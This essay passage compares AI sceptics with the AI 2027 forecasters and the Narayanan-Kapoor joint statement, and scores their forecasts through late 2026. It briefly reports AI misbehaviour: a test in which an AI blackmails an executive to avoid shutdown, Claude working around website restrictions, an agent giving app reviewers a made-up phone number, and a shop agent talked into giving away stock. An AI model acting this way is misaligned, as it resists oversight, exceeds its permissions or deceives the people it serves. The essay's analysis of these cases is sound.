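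In mathematics, Bender's explanation of good answers doesn't work when a model refutes a conjecture that nobody had refuted before, because the refutation can't have been in its training data. Yet the Riemann proof fits the octopus story better than one might expect, because Lean checks only form. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the result would be the same if nobody knew what a prime number was. Bender could say that Claude also only arranged symbols, but she would then have to accept that a system with no access to meaning can do what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years.

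### Whether danger requires understanding

In a footnote, *AI 2027* tells readers who don't think AI understands anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". Bender rejected this, saying it matters a great deal whether people believe what a chatbot tells them or realise that it is only synthetic text.

She is right that someone who thinks a chatbot therapist cares about them may well make bad decisions. But the footnote was about what an AI system could do, and a system that behaves as if it understands computer security can break into a computer.

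*"The AI Con" Con* makes a similar reply about consciousness. Bender and Hanna's book describes the doom scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have their own preferences. The reviewer answers that a system that carries out long plans doesn't need to be conscious to kill people. The reviewer believes that people have immaterial souls, so this answer doesn't depend on the human mind being just a computer.

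Bender came close to conceding the point in a later episode, Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). She described AI agents as machines for producing synthetic text that people have connected to other software, so that they take "random actions" in the world. Random actions can do a lot of damage if the other software runs a bank or a power station. And while using government websites that year, Claude worked around restrictions to finish its tasks, which "random" does not describe well.

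Hanna's version is better. She asked why anyone would focus on what an autonomous system might do when people in companies and government decide which critical systems to connect it to. This is close to Narayanan's argument about permission, and someone who thinks AI understands a great deal could still accept it.

### Objections to claims and objections to people

The podcast mixes objections to a document's claims with objections to whoever wrote it. Three episodes deal with safety work at length. Hanna was away for the 2024 episode, *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, and Bender's guest was Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist with some training in anthropology. They discussed Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, which included the attempt to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. The 2026 episode was about a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders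 had held a week earlier with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts.

| Subject | Some objections to the claims | Some objections to the people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's tests | Outsiders can't repeat them; they leave out real misuse | The lead author spoke at an effective altruism conference |
| *AI 2027* | It has an unrealistic picture of politics; its numbers are invented | They belong to the LessWrong circle |
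| Sanders's panel | Benchmarks don't measure real work; a famous blackmail test was fiction | They were all men; they don't deserve to be called scientists |

Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money. Many people in the movement and in AI safety also accept longtermism, the related view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Bender and Hanna often call such people "TESCREALists", after an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres invented for these two schools of thought and five others, including transhumanism.

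Some of the objections in the middle column are good. DeepMind tested versions of its models without the usual safety training, so nobody could reproduce the results with Google's public products. It also excluded "highly contextualized" misuse, such as a particular group spreading disinformation on social media. Alkhatib said that studying AI's harms without their context was like becoming a surgeon while disliking bodily fluids. Bender recognised that a study the paper cited for AI persuasion was about people using generated text to make extremist message boards look busier.

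Alkhatib's statistical complaint was weaker. DeepMind reported that its chatbots slightly increased donations. He answered that the 95% confidence intervals on the chart overlapped, so nobody could say there had been any effect, and called this the most basic statistics. But two such intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. Suppose two average donations each have a standard error of £0.50. Each interval extends £0.98 either way, so the two overlap whenever the averages differ by less than £1.96. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about £1.39. A difference of £1.60 would therefore be significant despite the overlap. He may still have been right about this chart, where he thought the overlap was large.

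Hanna's best objection to *AI 2027* drew on her own study of protest. In the scenario, 10,000 people march in Washington against AI. Hanna said that this is small for Washington, where 300,000 people turned out at the height of the protests against the Iraq War. She also said that people protest about jobs and the economy, not against a technology by itself. One of her listeners pointed out that the scenario never mentions unions. This matters because Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about whether the public would stop a government from handing power to AI, and the public does very little in the scenario.

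Bender noticed something similar about the AI systems in the scenario. One of them delays colonising space because waiting a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of the "light cone", the part of the universe that a civilisation could ever reach. Longtermists reason this way, and she found it suspicious that a superintelligence would happen to agree with the people who invented it.

The objections in the right-hand column don't show that anyone is wrong. The book traces longtermism back to eugenics, and *"The AI Con" Con* makes this point in reply by noting that a eugenicist also founded Planned Parenthood. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works on AI risk, is equally impatient with what he calls "grievance archaeology". But in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) then argues about people himself, offering psychological explanations for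 why AI ethicists dismiss the risk. One is that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everybody equally. He admits that this is speculation.

It matters who makes a claim when nobody else can check it. For example, outsiders can't see much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, so it is reasonable to ask who pays whom.

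One person who worried about extinction offered AI ethicists of Bender's school between $20 and $100 for an argument about the risk itself, not about the people who fear it. A link to an old argument would do, and Bender was on a short list of people who would get the full $100. Torres responded first, recommending a book of their own. But Torres thinks the extinction risk is real, and objects to longtermism and to the field that has grown up around the risk, so the response gave no reason to think the risk imaginary. The offer proves little about anyone who ignored it, since few academics would interrupt their work for $100.

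### Their arguments against the risk itself

The book does contain such arguments. *"The AI Con" Con* quotes Bender and Hanna rejecting alignment research because it presumes that AI development is inevitable. They add that what companies now sell as AI neither works nor helps most people, that nobody has defined AI precisely, and that there is no solid evidence that research is on a path towards it.

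The reviewer briefly rejected two of these arguments. People can plan for a biological weapon without thinking it inevitable, and explosions happen even though the word "explosion" is hard to define. The lack of evidence was a much better argument, but developments in 2026 have weakened it. The reviewer thought the book's picture of AI was accurate for about 2020 and had not changed since.

The reviewer is less fair about jobs, and wrongly sees a contradiction in saying both that AI is useless and that it will replace writers. An employer can replace a good writer with a bad machine because the machine is cheaper, which is one of the harms Bender and Hanna warn about.

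Bender and Hanna commented on the Sanders panel, where Krueger said that the leading companies used AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked what the evidence was. Some evidence has appeared since, most importantly METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

Bender and Hanna also doubted a coding benchmark on which the best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. They said the benchmark doesn't represent real programming and its answers might have been in the training data. Both doubts are sensible, and safety researchers share them, but neither applies to an open problem in mathematics.

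Tegmark told Sanders about an AI that learned it would be shut down at five o'clock, found evidence in the company's email that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Bender replied that Anthropic had written some interactive fiction with Claude, and that the output roughly matched this story. She was right that the executive didn't exist. But an agent that acts by producing text can do the same in a real inbox, and Claude misbehaved on real websites that October.

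Krueger thought superintelligence might take a couple of years, or perhaps five, and said he would be surprised if it took 20. Bender said she would be surprised too, because "I think it's never gonna happen!" She didn't say what would change her mind. In September, Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who always say they will reconsider after the next achievement. He recalled that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents escaped their containment and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

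Bender and Hanna recorded the Sanders episode on 4 May, 16 days before the news about Erdős's conjecture, and they don't seem to have said anything publicly about the mathematics of that autumn. Bender has complained that people use "the stochastic parrots argument" to name a general scepticism that isn't in her paper. She and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on the phrase in 2026, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*.

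Other critics have since kept much of Bender and Hanna's case without denying what AI can do. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accuses AI companies of using results like this proof as publicity for the superintelligence they want to build, and calls for democratic oversight. Its doubt that the proof is correct was misplaced, since Lean checks every step. But it treats programs that can investigate deep mathematical questions as a source of power and objects to who holds that power, which is a stronger objection than saying the programs don't work.

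### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In March 2023 an open letter, eventually signed by more than 33,000 people, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support, and Bender and her co-authors objected in a statement at the end of the month. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that would identify synthetic media. But they thought that fear of imaginary digital minds had overshadowed harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

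Bender and Hanna were making two claims. The first is that talk of extinction helps the companies by making their products sound enormously powerful. Häggström grants that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction and then raced ahead anyway. This is a good reason to doubt the companies' sincerity, but not to think the risk is small, and people such as Kokotajlo have made considerable sacrifices to warn of it.

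The other claim is that attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. Häggström points out that this is true only if total attention is fixed. Suppose ethicists get 60 out of 100 units of public attention to AI, and a scare about extinction raises the total to 150 but cuts their share from 60% to 50%. They would then get 75 units, so the scare would have helped them.

Häggström cites two preliminary studies whose results go against the claim, though neither is conclusive. Grunewald found that several measures of attention to AI ethics, and of resources for it, rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after the open letters that spring. GPT-4 also came out that spring, which might explain some of the rise. Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on present harms.

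Hanna makes a more specific claim that these studies don't test. She said that SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed, had crowded out bills on discrimination, labour protections and copyright. A legislature's time is limited, so this could be true even if public attention grew. Her own podcast offers some evidence against it, though. Bender mentioned that the US Senate had given one of its nine AI Insight Forums entirely to existential risk, which would leave eight for everything else. Sanders had also held a press conference with union leaders about AI and jobs a few weeks before his panel. The podcast's guest, Nathalie Maréchal, attended it and thought it was very good.

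Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that the calls for silence came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He also pointed out that Torres and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Bender, had quoted Geoffrey Hinton on extinction as a more serious threat than bias but left out his last 14 words, in which Hinton said that bias was happening now and was urgent.

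### Watters against both stories

Some critics of AI doom don't accept Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative either. On 23 November 2026, three days after the Riemann proof was announced, Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, gave a talk about this alternative, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters 2026). She thinks doomers exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. In their story, she says, technology "has all the agency; humans, none."

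But she thinks the word "normal" implies the same inevitability, because it presents AI as the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies, as though science always moved in one direction and people could only adapt. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America, and that engineers who claim to serve progress are protecting themselves from political scrutiny. She also asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and the later essay, since she doesn't think AI has started to work as advertised.

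Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor never called all AI snake oil, and they are not telling people to surrender, since they think people can shape the outcome.

She has still found a real gap. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how quickly schools, hospitals and courts will adopt AI and how to make that safe, but spend much less time on whether those institutions should adopt it. Bender ended her debate with Bubeck by telling the audience that nothing is inevitable, and that overstretched schools, hospitals and courts should refuse synthetic text because it is worse than nothing.

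## The joint statement of November 2025

Bender and Hanna refused to debate the *AI 2027* team. Narayanan and Kapoor debated the team several times and then wrote an article with them, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", which Asterisk published on 12 November 2025.

### How it came about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor and Larsen attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They spent two days looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with the others at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it expressed their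 views.

Their failure is less surprising than they thought, because Kokotajlo had told Narayanan a month earlier that the economy would look ordinary until after AI had taken over AI research. Two people can agree about nearly everything up to that point and still expect opposite outcomes afterwards.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described more friction at the same workshop. Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They easily talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined AI doing a growing share of the research until it did all of it, while others imagined that people would keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI couldn't yet do.

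### Conversations and rebuttals

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they would rather talk to their opponents than trade essays. In AI as Normal Technology, they described the two positions as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of interpreting evidence. A critic who interprets a single opposing claim through his own worldview will think his opponent clueless, and they felt that Alexander had done this to them. In a live conversation, either person can ask what the other means.

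The exchanges partly support this. Kokotajlo and Narayanan discovered on a podcast that they meant different things by superintelligence, and the alien colony story helped Narayanan see exactly where he disagreed. Cotra got Narayanan to name half a dozen observations that would change his mind, which Alexander's much longer reply did not do.

But written replies have been useful too. Alexander's reply led Narayanan and Kapoor to admit that they should have been clearer about self-improvement. It also gave figures that readers could trace, such as the 76% of doctors, whereas listeners are less likely to check a number they hear in a podcast. The CSET workshop showed that meeting in person does not guarantee understanding either.

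The joint statement combined the two methods, since its authors talked first and then had to find wording that everyone could accept. This made the statement somewhat vague. They agreed that AI would be a "big deal" and that research would not speed up "dramatically", which people with very different expectations can accept.

### The eleven points

In short, they agreed that:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
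2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came within the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not have arrived by then.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Developers should be open about safety, and independent auditors should check their systems.
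9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

### Normal until strong AGI

The first two points depend on whether strong AGI exists. Before it does, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. If AI takes over part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck. Strong AGI would remove this protection, because it could learn the next task at least as well as people could. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conceded that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

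Anyone who accepts both points has only one large question left, which is whether strong AGI will come that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't, because they don't believe a company can build it in a lab, for instance by scaling language models. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so developing it would require real-world feedback, which takes time. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their thesis, calls this dependence on lessons from actual use a hallmark of normal technology. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think automated researchers will get around the need for this feedback. The dispute is therefore largely the same as Cotra and Narayanan's over whether skills transfer.

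The concession in point 2 is smaller than it looks, because strong AGI is by definition at least as good as top humans at learning and adapting, and it would be hard to accept that definition and still call the result normal. The word "deploys" is also open to interpretation. If a company built strong AGI in 2028 and used it only for its own research, Kokotajlo would say the dangerous part had begun, while Narayanan could point out that no hospital, bank or government had yet agreed to use it.

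The two points barely cover the stage just before strong AGI. A reader of Asterisk asked whether AI would still be normal if it did 60% to 70% of AI research tasks and people supplied the new ideas. If those tasks took 60% to 70% of research time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.5 to 3.3, even if AI did them instantly. That would be a substantial change, though far from an explosion. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen allowed that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

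### What benchmarks measure

Points 3 to 5 are predictions. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing AI, and it is *saturated* when AI does at least as well on it as human experts. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their examples included Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, SWE-Bench, which tests programming, and RE-Bench, which tests the engineering side of AI research. They thought the same might happen with the ARC-AGI puzzles, although the name suggests a test for artificial general intelligence.

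The two sides agreed on the scores but disagreed about what the scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent. They and their colleagues later wrote in AI as Normal Technology that a task precise enough to make a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, whatever the scores. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that scores overstate usefulness, but think the gap is smaller. They treat RE-Bench results as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

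So even if the prediction comes true, it will hardly help anyone choose between the two views. Suppose one side thought saturation 90% likely and the other thought it 80% likely. If saturation happens, a reader who began undecided should move only from 50% to about 53% in favour of the first side.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the difference between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

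The two sides also have different expectations behind their agreement on point 5. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do most physical work, but they expect this to happen gradually and leave people plenty to do, such as controlling the AI. The *AI 2027* team considers something as important as the internet to be only the first stage.

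### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | By when | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Doubtful |
| AI can't work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Mostly wrong for software |
| One system may saturate all the named benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple errands | End of 2029 | Holding up so far |
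| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive | Before 2029 | Open |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | No date | Too vague to score |

Whether AI research has sped up dramatically depends on what "dramatically" means. Cotra notes that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. She concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A twofold speedup is much smaller than Kokotajlo's 25-fold, but it is probably more than most readers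 of the joint statement expected within a year.

Carlini himself produced early evidence against the forecast about working alone. In February 2026 he had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. AI as Normal Technology also describes hundreds of AI agents that worked on a web browser for a week without interruption. They wrote over a million lines of code, though the browser was far from ready for ordinary users.

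The same article says that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks within two years and was close to saturating many of their replacements. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what this means, since project maintainers would reject most SWE-Bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

AI still makes mistakes on simple things. The joint statement said that AI could do everyday tasks well on average and still, at its worst, do far worse than any person would. This fits what has happened since: *AI as Normal Technology* notes that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy.

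By autumn 2026, AI assistants were booking train tickets for reviewers, who were satisfied. But the agent that published an iPhone app for Kapoor and his colleagues gave Apple's app reviewers a made-up phone number, and Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a Claude agent running a small shop to give away its stock.

This forecast was very safe. The joint statement says only that none of its co-authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, which would not be proved wrong even if AI could book every flight perfectly by then.

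Their claim about scientific discovery was riskier, and it turned out to be wrong. Six months after they published the statement, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The Riemann proof is a weaker example of *independent* discovery, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 477* that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the results in mathematics don't depend on his word.

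Someone could defend the forecast by denying that mathematics is a science, or by requiring AI to choose its own problems. Some evidence suggests that open-ended research is harder for AI. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reported one failure in July. But the forecast covered new science in general, and neither side made an exception for problems whose answers a computer can check.

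The last disagreement is new. When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had recently pushed their AGI forecasts back to 2030 or later, which seemed reasonable for a while. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up progress. According to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November 2026.

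Later that month, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who argued against him, put the chance at about 20%. Kokotajlo could therefore no longer sign the sentence that says strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor have not announced a similar change. The two sides disagree more about the next few years than they did at the workshop.

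Both sides underestimated AI's ability to make discoveries independently and how long it could work alone, and arguably how much it would speed up research. This is a reason to be cautious about treating agreement between opponents as a safe middle estimate.

### Agreement on policy

The remaining six points are recommendations, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought mattered more than shared beliefs. They expected even the relatively easy ones to be very hard to carry out. They saw little hope for the more radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want if governments couldn't manage the easier ones.

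Both sides want society to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagree about whether outside safeguards could contain a superhuman one. They also disagree about how long people should keep AI away from critical systems such as nuclear weapons and government decision-making. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team suggested that people might reasonably hand important decisions to an AI one day, after rigorous proof that it was safe. Narayanan thinks that giving AI legal authority would mean people had already lost.

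The *AI 2027* team now wants much more than the joint statement asks for. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder request from July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity fits point 9 fairly well, but Narayanan and Kapoor never agreed that anyone should use it.

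### Transparency and auditing

Governments have met some of the calls for openness. By January 2026 the European Union had a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed SB 53, a transparency law that also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. But Toner and colleagues found that these measures did little to reveal how far companies had automated their own research. Outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to release. EU law might not apply to an AI system that a company used only internally and outside Europe, which is the situation point 11 is about.

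More disclosure rules could have a drawback. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were fairly willing to share information informally, and strict legal duties might give the companies' lawyers more say over what officials hear.

METR's work at Anthropic is closer to what the joint statement asked for, because outsiders studied internal data and published their own conclusions. But they needed Anthropic's permission, and its redactions kept much of the best evidence from the public. Both Salvaggio and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out these redactions.

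METR dated the acceleration to October 2025, a month before Kapoor, Kokotajlo and the others warned against rapid improvement in secret. Claude visibly improved over the following year, but outsiders had little way of knowing how much of the improvement was Claude's own work.

### The promised metrics

At the end of the joint statement, its authors wrote that they were still working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming. A year later, they don't seem to have published any joint metrics or revised the statement.

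The closest thing to it is probably the list of indicators in the CSET report, which Larsen co-wrote after a workshop that Kapoor also attended. Toner and colleagues suggested tracking whether AI can handle long or messy tasks and learn new skills as it works. They also wanted to know what happens inside the companies, such as how large a task researchers delegate to AI and how long a company keeps its best model to itself.

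They described AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmark for the top two steps and warned that evidence about them might come only shortly before full automation.

Meanwhile, each side has built its own measures. The AI Futures Project compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates how much AI speeds up software work. Narayanan and Kapoor had planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system. In 2026 they and 15 colleagues started CRUX, which gives agents long real-world tasks such as publishing an iPhone app. CRUX's members have differing expectations about AI, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team was among its founding authors. The group plans to test the automation of AI research in a later experiment.

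Better measurements may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues observed that each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software around it. If AI automates more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Something similar has already happened with METR's assessment. The *AI 2027* team brought its forecasts forward sharply in response, while Narayanan had said months earlier that he expected fast progress on exactly the kind of task METR measured. A joint metric would be more useful if both sides first wrote down which results would count against their views.
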